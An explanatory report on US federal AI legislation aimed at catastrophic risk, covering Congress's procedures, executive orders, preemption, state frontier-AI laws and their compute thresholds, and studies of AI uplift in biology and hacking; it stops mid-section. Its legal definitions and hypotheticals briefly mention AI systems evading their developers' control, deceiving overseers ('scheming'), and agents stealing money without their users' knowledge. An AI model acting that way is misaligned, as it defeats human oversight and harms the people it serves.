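# Catastrophic-risk arguments in the politics of US federal AI legislation

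## How federal AI rules are made, and what the law requires today

People who make catastrophic-risk arguments in AI policy say that the most capable AI systems could contribute to harm on a very large scale, and that government should act before that happens. The most capable general-purpose models at any given time are called frontier models, and most proposed rules would apply to frontier developers, the companies that train them, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Some of the arguments concern misuse, in which a person uses a model to do harm, for instance by making a weapon or mounting a cyberattack. Others concern loss of control, in which a system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop it. Throughout the debate, politicians cite rivalry with China both for and against regulation.

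Catastrophic-risk arguments became a regular part of federal politics in 2023. Since then, two presidents have issued executive orders on AI and members of both parties have introduced bills. But Congress has not passed a law requiring frontier developers in general to guard against catastrophe, though several states have. Opinions about the risk explain only part of that difference, because passing any federal law is hard.

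### How a bill becomes law

A member of the House or the Senate introduces a bill, and it goes to a committee that handles its subject. Most bills go no further. If the committee's chair takes one up, members may hold hearings and then a markup, a meeting at which they amend the text and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. Both chambers must then pass identical text before it can go to the president.

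Committee approval does not entitle a bill to a vote of the full chamber. The majority party's leaders largely control the schedule, and many bills that clear committee wait until they expire. A bill that reaches the floor normally needs a simple majority to pass either chamber, but senators may prolong debate indefinitely (the filibuster), and ending debate requires the votes of 60 of the 100 senators (cloture). Republicans began 2025 with 53 seats, so even a united party needed seven votes from the other side. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, asked "do we get bipartisan agreement?" when he discussed a possible AI markup in September 2026. One large exception to the 60-vote rule is reconciliation, a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority. Senate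 rules confine it to provisions whose main effect is on spending or taxes, so a safety duty for AI companies would have difficulty qualifying.

The president can sign a bill or veto it. Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, which means 67 votes in a full Senate. Congressional leaders seldom give floor time to a bill they expect to fail, so a president's opposition can matter well before a bill reaches the White House. In September 2026, President Donald Trump opposed new restrictions on American AI companies, and Roll Call found no AI safety bill with close to the support it would need.

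A bill also fails if it is not enacted before the end of the two-year Congress in which it was introduced. Senators John Thune, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, got an AI accountability bill through committee in the previous Congress, but it lapsed, and in September 2026 they were still working on a successor. Every pending bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it is enacted first.

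The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual bill that sets defense policy, is an appealing vehicle for other legislation because Congress has enacted one every year for more than six decades. A measure that could never get its own time on the Senate floor can pass as part of the NDAA, and a senator who dislikes the addition must decide whether to vote against the whole defense bill. But leaders of the two armed services committees negotiate the final text, usually late in the year and largely in private, and they tend to drop additions that might endanger the rest of the bill.

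### What an executive order can do

A statute can impose duties on private companies, with penalties that courts enforce, and it stays in force until Congress repeals it or a court strikes it down. An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. The president can use one to tell agencies to write guidance, change what the government buys or bring lawsuits, but it can bind a company only where the Constitution or an existing statute gives the president that power. President Joe Biden's order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require reports from developers of the largest models. The next president can cancel an order with a signature, and Trump revoked Biden's on his first day back in office.

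Trump's order of 11 December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to the law firm DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order could not repeal those laws, and California's statute on frontier models took effect on schedule three weeks later.

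### Preemption

Congress can override state laws, which Trump's order could not do alone. Under the Constitution, federal law displaces conflicting state law, which is called preemption. Congress may write preemption into a statute expressly, or courts may infer it, for example where nobody could obey both laws at once.

A federal floor sets a minimum and lets states go further. The federal minimum wage works like this, and many states require more. A federal ceiling prohibits states from adding requirements, as in airline deregulation, where Congress barred states from setting rules on fares and routes. The choice matters for AI because a weak federal law with a ceiling could leave developers with fewer duties than they have now. Congress can also put a time limit on preemption. A draft released in June 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts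 Democrat, would displace state AI laws for three years, according to Kelley (2026), *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. Roll Call described the affected laws as those on AI development.

States can likewise choose whether to override the rules of their own cities and counties. California's frontier AI law overrides local rules adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

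### CAISI and the departments that might take charge

The federal government already has an office that tests advanced AI models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a measurement and standards agency in the Commerce Department. It was called the AI Safety Institute under Biden, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. Developers give CAISI access to their models by agreement, and it has no general power to stop a release or fine a company.

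It also lacks a secure legal basis, so an administration could reorganize or close it. On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for an Obernolte bill to establish the center by statute, under the slightly different name Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the bill would authorize $20 million a year through fiscal 2032. Obernolte called that "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it, saying nobody yet knew the right figure. An authorization only permits spending. The money comes through separate appropriations bills, and for fiscal 2026 Congress had provided up to $10 million.

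Several of the broader bills would give a department new duties, and their sponsors do not agree on which one:

- **Commerce.** The Obernolte–Trahan bill would place responsibility for AI safety here. Trahan's case for it was openness: the work would be "out in the open where the public can see it", and not inside the national security agencies.
- **Energy.** Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would have this department run a testing program for advanced AI. It oversees the national laboratories, including those that design nuclear weapons, so it has both secure facilities and large computers.
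- **Homeland Security.** Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would let this department order a model shut down. It already contains the main civilian cybersecurity agency.

### What binds frontier developers in December 2026

No federal statute requires frontier developers in general to assess catastrophic risks, publish safety plans or report dangerous incidents. Ordinary federal law, from fraud statutes to export controls, still applies to them, and Trump has argued that the government already has "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. But those laws were not written to address catastrophic risks from AI, and the specific duties come from state law.

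California's law came first. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed its successor, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. The statute, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

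A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic capabilities, what it does when it finds them, how it protects unreleased model weights (the trained parameters) from theft, and how it handles risks from models it uses only internally. With each new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and any role outside evaluators played in them. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

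Smaller frontier developers have fewer obligations. They must publish basic facts about each model, such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Like the large companies, they must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovery. If someone faces imminent death or serious injury, they must report to a suitable authority within 24 hours. No frontier developer, large or small, may make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against safety staff who tell the state attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers about a serious danger.

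SB 53 lets each developer decide which capabilities count as dangerous and what precautions are enough. The state can penalize a developer for breaking its own published rules, but not for writing lax ones. The maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company in the "large" category. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller one that fails to report an incident breaks the law without facing the fine.

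New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, began as a different law and ended up close to California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes, which the legislature passed separately and she signed on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment adopted California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million, as the law firm MoFo's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* sets out. Much of the final text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, matches SB 53 almost word for word, including the duties to publish a framework and a report on each model. The main differences are these:

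| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Ordinary deadline for incident reports | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining, or having reason to believe, that an incident occurred |
| Registration | None | Large developers file a statement and renew it at least every two years |
| Cost of oversight | No special charge | Large developers pay in shares |
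| Power to add reporting duties by regulation | None | Yes |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | None in the act |

New York bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current registration statement on file. This rule is much weaker than a license, because the statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the act does not make filing depend on whether a model is safe. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can add reporting duties without new legislation, and that power may matter more over time.

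That office opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and a week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). The act's duties do not apply until January, although some coverage treated the portal's opening as the start of the law.

Illinois's SB 315 goes further on one point, requiring annual independent audits of developers' safety practices (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 and said that "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). It takes effect in 2027 (Chip Dispatch, 2026, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*). As of December 2026, California's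 is the only one of the three laws in force.

California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. California and New York may also each designate a federal incident-reporting rule at least as strict as their own. Developers could then meet the state's reporting duty by complying with the federal rule. No general federal statute of that kind exists yet.

### Timeline, October 2023 to December 2026

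- **30 October 2023:** Biden signs an executive order requiring developers of the largest models to report safety-test results to the government.
- **29 September 2024:** Newsom vetoes California's SB 1047.
- **20 January 2025:** Trump revokes Biden's order.
- **1 July 2025:** The Senate votes 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- **29 September 2025:** Newsom signs SB 53, which takes effect on 1 January 2026.
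- **11 December 2025:** Trump orders federal agencies to challenge state AI laws.
- **19 December 2025:** Hochul signs the RAISE Act.
- **4 June 2026:** Obernolte and Trahan release their draft federal framework.
- **25 June 2026:** The House Science Committee approves a bill to put CAISI into law.
- **6 July 2026:** Pritzker signs Illinois's SB 315.
- **3 November 2026:** Voters elect the Congress that convenes in January 2027.
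- **10 November 2026:** New York opens registration for large frontier developers.

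## What bills mean by a catastrophic risk and a dual-use model

California's and New York's laws apply only to very large models and very large harms, and most of the federal proposals follow the same pattern. If a model falls outside a law's definitions, its developer has no duties under that law, however much damage someone later does with the model.

### From dangerous abilities to counted deaths

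"Dual-use" is an arms-control term for things with both civilian and military uses, such as centrifuges. President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (October 2023) applied the term to AI. It defines a "dual-use foundation model" mainly by what the model can do. Such a model is trained on broad data, has many possible uses and contains at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It also shows "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security", to economic security or to public health.

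The order gives three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automatically finding and exploiting software flaws for powerful cyberattacks; and evading human control through deception. It sets no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount of damage. A model qualifies if someone could easily modify it to perform well at these tasks, and safeguards against dangerous use do not exempt it.

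If a model is defined by its abilities, nobody can be sure it qualifies until someone has built and tested it. The order therefore applied its reporting duties to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. The Commerce Department could later replace these thresholds. The dual-use idea returned in Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* interprets that order's "covered frontier models" as potential dual-use tools.

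California's SB 53, in the text that AGORA reproduces, starts from the harm. A catastrophic risk is "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will contribute materially to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. Deaths and serious injuries go into one count, so 51 serious injuries are enough. The harm has to arise from "a single incident" in which the model does at least one of these things:

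- gives "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

SB 53 excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model, so a developer cannot excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a rival's chatbot gives it too. This is roughly a legal test of uplift, the extra ability a model gives someone over what they could do with other available tools. The law also excludes lawful federal activity, and harm from the model combined with other software unless the model contributed materially.

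In July 2026 Representatives Obernolte and Trahan turned their June draft into the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. Most of its definition of catastrophic risk matches that of California's SB 53 word for word. But where SB 53 has "expert-level assistance", the FRONTIER Act has assistance "that is not publicly available", and it adds cyber weapons to the list of weapons. Under SB 53 a cyberattack counts if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so an attack in which a criminal gang directed the model at every step would seem to fall outside all three categories, however much damage it caused. The federal bill would cover much of that gap.

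The FRONTIER Act also excludes "the loss of value of equity" from property. An attack that cut a company's market value by $5 billion would not reach the threshold unless it also did $1 billion of other damage.

The two texts also differ on the "critical safety incidents" that developers must report. In SB 53, theft of model weights or loss of control generally counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The FRONTIER Act drops that condition. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of the federal bill's four triggers require no harm, while the government could still act only on large events.

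The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, uses the term "adverse AI incident" and sets no casualty threshold. The term covers loss of control, a risk of weaponization by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, "scheming behavior" (deceiving the people in charge), and "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". Parts of this definition are extremely broad. Loss of control, for example, covers a system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming", which would include a chatbot that writes 300 words when its user asked for 200. This breadth matters less than it would in a criminal statute, because the bill uses the term mainly to set what the Energy Department tests for.

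| | Order 14110 (revoked) | SB 53 | S. 2938 | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm threshold | None | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident | None | As SB 53, but falls in share value do not count |
| Kinds of harm | Serious risks to security, economic security or public health, such as weapons, cyberattacks and evasion of control | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks and certain crimes by a model without meaningful oversight; evasion of control | Loss of control; weaponization; threats to infrastructure; erosion of liberties, competition and labor markets; scheming | As SB 53, plus help with cyber weapons |
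| Compute threshold | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for biological-sequence models | 10^26, including later fine-tuning | 10^26 | 10^26, including later fine-tuning |
| Company-size test | None | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year, for the heavier duties | None | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion ("large"), or above $5 billion and at least $10 billion ("very large") |

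H.R. 9925 is the July version of the FRONTIER Act. Trahan has since released a revised version, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not formally signed on to it.

Neither SB 53's definition nor the FRONTIER Act's explains the choice of 50 people or $1 billion, but other proposals have used the same figures. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) described a confidential draft bill by Anthropic, obtained by Politico, that made them the condition for blocking a model. Tech Times' *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reported that critics called the proposal autocratic and argued that it would let technology companies "dictate acceptable body counts".

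This criticism would be unfair to SB 53, where the number defines the risks a developer must study and disclose. Causing 20 deaths is no more lawful than before. The criticism is stronger where the number limits what the government may do. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes an "imminent catastrophic risk" as the condition for an emergency order against a model. Officials who expected 30 deaths or serious injuries, and less than $1 billion in damage, would need another law to act under.

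The size tests also differ more than they appear to. California's revenue test would leave a company with only the lighter duties if it raised billions from investors and spent the money on training but sold very little. The June federal draft also set its threshold at $500 million in revenue, according to a Roll Call article that ArcaMax reprinted. By July the sponsors had switched to a test that combines revenue and spending, which covers more companies of this kind. But a developer must meet both parts of the test to count as "large", so one that spent $3 billion over three years and took in $40 million would still not qualify.

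### How the compute test works

Engineers estimate the computing that goes into a training run with a rule of thumb:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. For each token, making a prediction takes the model about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about twice as much arithmetic, so the total is about six operations per parameter per token.

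Training a model with 5×10^11 (500 billion) parameters on 3×10^13 (30 trillion) tokens takes 6 × 5×10^11 × 3×10^13 = 9×10^25 operations, just under the threshold of 10^26. Training it on 4×10^13 tokens takes 1.2×10^26 operations, which is over the threshold. The model would reach the threshold at about 33 trillion tokens, and a version trained on slightly fewer tokens would be very hard to tell from one trained on slightly more.

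Order 14110 also required reports on computing clusters able to perform 10^20 operations a second. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days, though real training is slower.

A major advantage of the test is that a developer can do this calculation before training starts. California's Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions every year and consider, among other things, whether companies can find out early that the law covers them and whether outsiders can check. A compute threshold does well on early warning but less well on outside checking, because outsiders usually have to estimate the compute used. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) cited analysts who thought only a few models had crossed the threshold, including models from OpenAI and xAI, with other laboratories likely to follow soon.

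### Why a fixed threshold weakens

Falling costs make the test less accurate in two ways. Cheaper computing lets more developers afford 10^26 operations, including some well behind the leaders. The law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warned of this "scope creep". Better training methods have the opposite effect, because they let a developer reach a dangerous level of ability with less computing. If methods improved enough to halve the requirement each year, a model that needed 1.2×10^26 operations would need 6×10^25 a year later, and the law would not cover its developer.

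Missing a dangerous model seems more serious than wrongly covering a harmless one, which creates some paperwork for the developer but doesn't defeat the purpose of the threshold. The Carnegie Endowment gave the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models fell below the threshold in 2025. CAISI, the federal testing office, had found them far easier to hijack or jailbreak (talk out of their safeguards) than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

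Model design can widen the gap, because some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token and the rule of thumb counts only those. A trillion-parameter model that uses 50 billion for each token would take 9×10^24 operations to train on 3×10^13 tokens, less than a tenth of the threshold.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", can also keep a model below the compute threshold. Training a student with 5×10^10 parameters on 10^13 tokens takes 3×10^24 operations, or 3 percent of the threshold, even if the teacher was far above it. The student may gain much of the teacher's ability. Neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act has a clear rule for adding the teacher's training compute to the student's.

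Developers also do a growing share of the work after initial training. Suppose the model trained with 9×10^25 operations later uses another 2×10^25 in reinforcement learning, where it practices tasks and is rewarded for success. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act count both stages, so the model's total rises to 1.1×10^26 and crosses the threshold. The definitions in Order 14110 and S. 2938 do not explicitly include the later stage. None of the four thresholds counts the computing a model uses while it works. A developer can get considerably better results without any more training by giving a model more time on each problem or running a thousand copies together.

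### What could replace or supplement it

Lawmakers could keep the compute test and let someone adjust it, but the existing versions give officials little power to do so. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature, and amendments removed the attorney general's power to adjust the law's scope, according to a California Assembly committee analysis (2025). Under S. 2938, the energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it.

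The FRONTIER Act would require a new under secretary of commerce to set the thresholds so that they capture the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". But the same provision allows the under secretary only to raise the thresholds. More efficient training is a reason to lower a compute threshold, which the under secretary would have no power to do.

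Some states have tried spending as a measure. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, describes a Michigan bill with no compute threshold. The bill would cover any company that had spent at least $100 million in the past year, including $5 million on a single model. Spending is easy to audit, and a spending threshold would cover some distilled models, but it becomes outdated, as a compute threshold does, because the price of a given ability keeps falling.

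A bill could also let officials designate the models it covers. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in the US House, provides for this. Designation could cover a capable model that took little computing to train, but it would also give officials more discretion and developers less warning. Order 14110 compromises by setting a separate, lower computing threshold for biological models, a field where small models might be dangerous.

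Compute is generally a reasonable way to choose which models to test first, but a poor measure of how dangerous they are. A law could use both a compute threshold and a power to designate models, and there is no obvious reason to choose between them.

### Trying the definitions on hard cases

Suppose a terrorist group uses an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run, to prepare a biological attack that kills hundreds of people. The model has 7 billion parameters, and its developer trained it on 1.5×10^13 tokens, which took about 6×10^23 operations. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act set the threshold for a frontier model roughly 160 times higher. Both define a catastrophic risk as one from a frontier model, so the attack would not legally count as a catastrophe. S. 2938 would not require the developer to submit the model for testing either.

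Executive Order 14110 would not have covered an ordinary chatbot of this size either, but a model of the same size trained mainly on biological sequences would have passed the order's 10^23 reporting threshold. California's legislators acknowledged the gap in SB 53, with a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and that the state may then need another law.

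Suppose a startup downloads a model that took 1.2×10^26 operations to train, spends another 10^22 on fine-tuning, and removes its safeguards. The copy still counts as a frontier model because of the total computing used to train it. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computing on the model, so the startup appears not to qualify. The FRONTIER Act's wording is looser, and lawyers could argue over whether the original training counts toward the startup's total. S. 2938 settles the question by covering anyone who "owns, or substantially modifies" an advanced system for use in commerce, although "owns" could also cover companies that have only bought one.

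SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act count making a model available for modification as deployment, so a foreseeable catastrophe from altered copies belongs in the risk assessment of the company that released the original. Order 14110 reached a similar result through its language about models that someone could easily modify.

In a third case, 20,000 AI agents working for different users each steal $60,000 through fraud over six months, without their users' knowledge. The thefts total $1.2 billion, and both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act list theft by a model without meaningful oversight. But both definitions of catastrophic risk require a "single incident", a phrase neither text defines. If one faulty update caused all the thefts, a court might well treat them as one incident. If the agents had merely learned similar habits, it probably would not, and neither definition allows losses from separate incidents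 to be added together.

The FRONTIER Act might still cover the thefts under its loss-of-control category, which requires no minimum damage, but it does not define loss of control either. S. 2938 handles this case most easily because it has no threshold. Congress could fix the other two bills by adding a sentence that requires related harms from the same model to be counted together.

### Narrow bills and the harms they leave out

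The last case is mass unemployment. Suppose companies replace ten million workers with AI systems that do exactly what their operators want. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act do not cover this case, because nobody has built a weapon or lost control of anything, and lost wages are not damage to property in the ordinary sense. Order 14110's reference to "national economic security" might be stretched to cover it, although the order's examples all concern weapons, hacking or loss of control. S. 2938 mentions labor markets, but it joins them with "and" to civil liberties and economic competition, so a strict reader could require damage to all three.

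A narrow bill deliberately covers only catastrophic risks from frontier models and leaves jobs, bias, copyright and child safety to other laws. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, Obernolte argues that the FRONTIER Act "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models" and gives those developers clear rules. People who disagree about copyright or content moderation can also support the same narrow bill. By contrast, the draft bill from the office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, combines an evaluation program for advanced AI with rules on children's online safety, AI companions and the filtering of social media feeds.

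Critics object that narrow bills neglect harms people already suffer to guard against harms that may never come. The objection is stronger when a bill also overrides state law, because people could then lose protections they have. In the article that ArcaMax reprinted, one critic of the June draft said, "A national AI standard should protect at least as much as it preempts". The critic added that states had already done far more on child safety and consumer protection.

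The sponsors responded by also narrowing the preemption. Trahan's office lists what states would keep under the July bill, including general laws, rules for those who deploy or use AI, and laws protecting minors. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, had opposed the June draft but endorsed the FRONTIER Act after the changes, according to Capitol Releases.

Another, more general reply is that different harms need different tools. Testing a model before release may reveal that it can help someone make a pathogen, but it will do little about unemployment. Unemployment would come from models working well, and governments would more naturally address it through taxes, benefits and training.

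These replies answer the charge that a narrow bill takes protections away. They are less convincing for people whose problem no state has solved, because Congress has limited time for AI, and members who have passed one AI law may feel less pressure to pass a second. But adding a line about jobs to a safety bill might not help those people much. S. 2938, which has broader language, would have the Energy Department study the threat to labor markets and send Congress recommendations, but it contains no money or legal protection for anyone out of work.

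## The argument from weapons and cyberattacks

A member of Congress can accept the misuse argument without believing that an AI system will ever act on its own. The danger in this argument comes from people, such as a terrorist looking for a pathogen or a foreign intelligence service trying to get into a power company's network. The conclusion is that federal law should make frontier developers take precautions. Four premises lead to it:

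1. Frontier models give attackers real uplift.
2. When an attack happens, the developer bears only part of the cost.
3. The precautions that developers take voluntarily are uneven.
4. A federal duty would lower the risk at an acceptable cost.

Researchers have done a lot to measure uplift but very little to measure what a federal duty would achieve, so the later steps of the argument have less evidence to support them.

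### Uplift in biology

The first controlled studies found little advantage from using a model. In an OpenAI study of 100 people, GPT-4 gave at most a mild advantage over the internet alone, and a RAND exercise found no significant difference between attack plans that teams made with and without a model, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). But RAND's teams used models from the summer of 2023, which are very old for this field.

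Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a laboratory trial with 153 people who had minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, with the safety filters switched off, and 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people with models (5.2 percent) and five without them (6.6 percent) finished the core tasks.

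This result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with models and 19 percent without, but so few people finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. People with models also did better on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

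Some readers took the result as proof that biology depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how acquired only by doing the work. Others thought the models weren't good enough yet. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found support for the second view in the participants' notebooks and chat logs. Before one of the hands-on tasks, participants had to choose the right materials and method, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the right materials, but according to the notebooks, only 29 went on to use the right materials with the right method. Of those 29, 12 (41 percent) succeeded. The models had often given bad advice, and models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. Some of the other participants might have failed the lab work even with the right materials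 and method, but the reanalysis makes it hard to rely on the 2025 result as a description of current models.

Uplift is much larger when the whole task is done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult problems from eight sets of biosecurity-related tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores for comparison. The models often did better working alone than the novices did with them, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. But only ten people did the written and multiple-choice tasks, and answering questions about virology is very different from making a weapon.

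*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) widened the comparison to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers, mostly from Amazon, asked people with limited scientific training to write attack plans, and experts graded the plans without knowing who had used a model. The model's instructions were sometimes as good as an expert's, but the researchers confirmed a material improvement in the plans only for radiological weapons.

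Developers run their own trials before release. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked biologists with doctorates to write a full protocol for recovering a difficult virus, and graders looked for 18 errors that would each ruin the procedure. The twelve people using the new model averaged 4.3 such errors, compared with 6.6 for the ten using an earlier Anthropic model. Nobody produced a complete protocol. In a separate exercise, the typical expert judged that the model saved meaningful time but was less useful than a knowledgeable specialist. Anthropic concluded that, with its safeguards, the risk of catastrophe from known weapons was very low but not negligible, and that the model was not capable enough to significantly help skilled teams create new ones.

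Anthropic has since become less sure of this judgment. It called it "much less clear" for Mythos 5, and said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, but still put the model below the threshold for novel weapons, "with some uncertainty".

A company has reason to exaggerate these abilities, because they are good advertising, and reason to play them down, because a finding of greater risk could delay a product. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* urged Anthropic to have outsiders assess the risk independently, which seems the obvious remedy. Still, company and outside research point in a fairly consistent direction. The uplift premise looks sound for planning and troubleshooting in biology, but none of these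 studies shows a novice completing an entire dangerous project because of a model.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

The evidence on hacking is better, because researchers can let a model attack a copy of a real system without hurting anyone. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*. The company did not offer it to the public, but gave selected organizations access through Project Glasswing, with up to $100 million in usage credits, so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything similar.

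The announcement alarmed governments, and by early May the White House was considering rules on model releases. Many security specialists were calmer. Isaac Evans, who runs the software security firm Semgrep, called the model "a real technical advance" but thought policymakers had overreacted, according to Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026). *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* reports that the cryptographer Bruce Schneier called the episode a marketing stunt. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that early users found people still had to direct the model and check its work.

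In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence. Its *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a flaw in software from exploiting the flaw to make the software do something its owner doesn't want, two skills that much of the argument had treated as one. On exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests and put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend. Some people had rated the two models as equals because, Epoch AI explained, several early comparisons used either a weaker version of Mythos Preview or tests that were too easy to separate them. The UK government's AI Security Institute also found a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks.

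The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organizations was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. The rise could reflect a much better model, but it could also reflect the great deal of extra searching that Glasswing paid for. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily audited piece of software, had already searched it with several AI tools, and Mythos Preview found one more flaw, which was minor.

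When defenders find a flaw before attackers do, everyone can be safer if someone fixes it. Epoch AI warned that if AI models that can find flaws became widely available, organizations would probably have to patch much faster or suffer many more successful attacks.

So the uplift premise is well supported for cyberattacks, at least for skilled users. The best objection is that defenders get the uplift too, and have the advantage of working openly on their own code. Which side gains more probably depends on how quickly people install patches, and a hospital with old equipment and two IT staff will be far slower than a browser maker.

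### Who would pay for an attack

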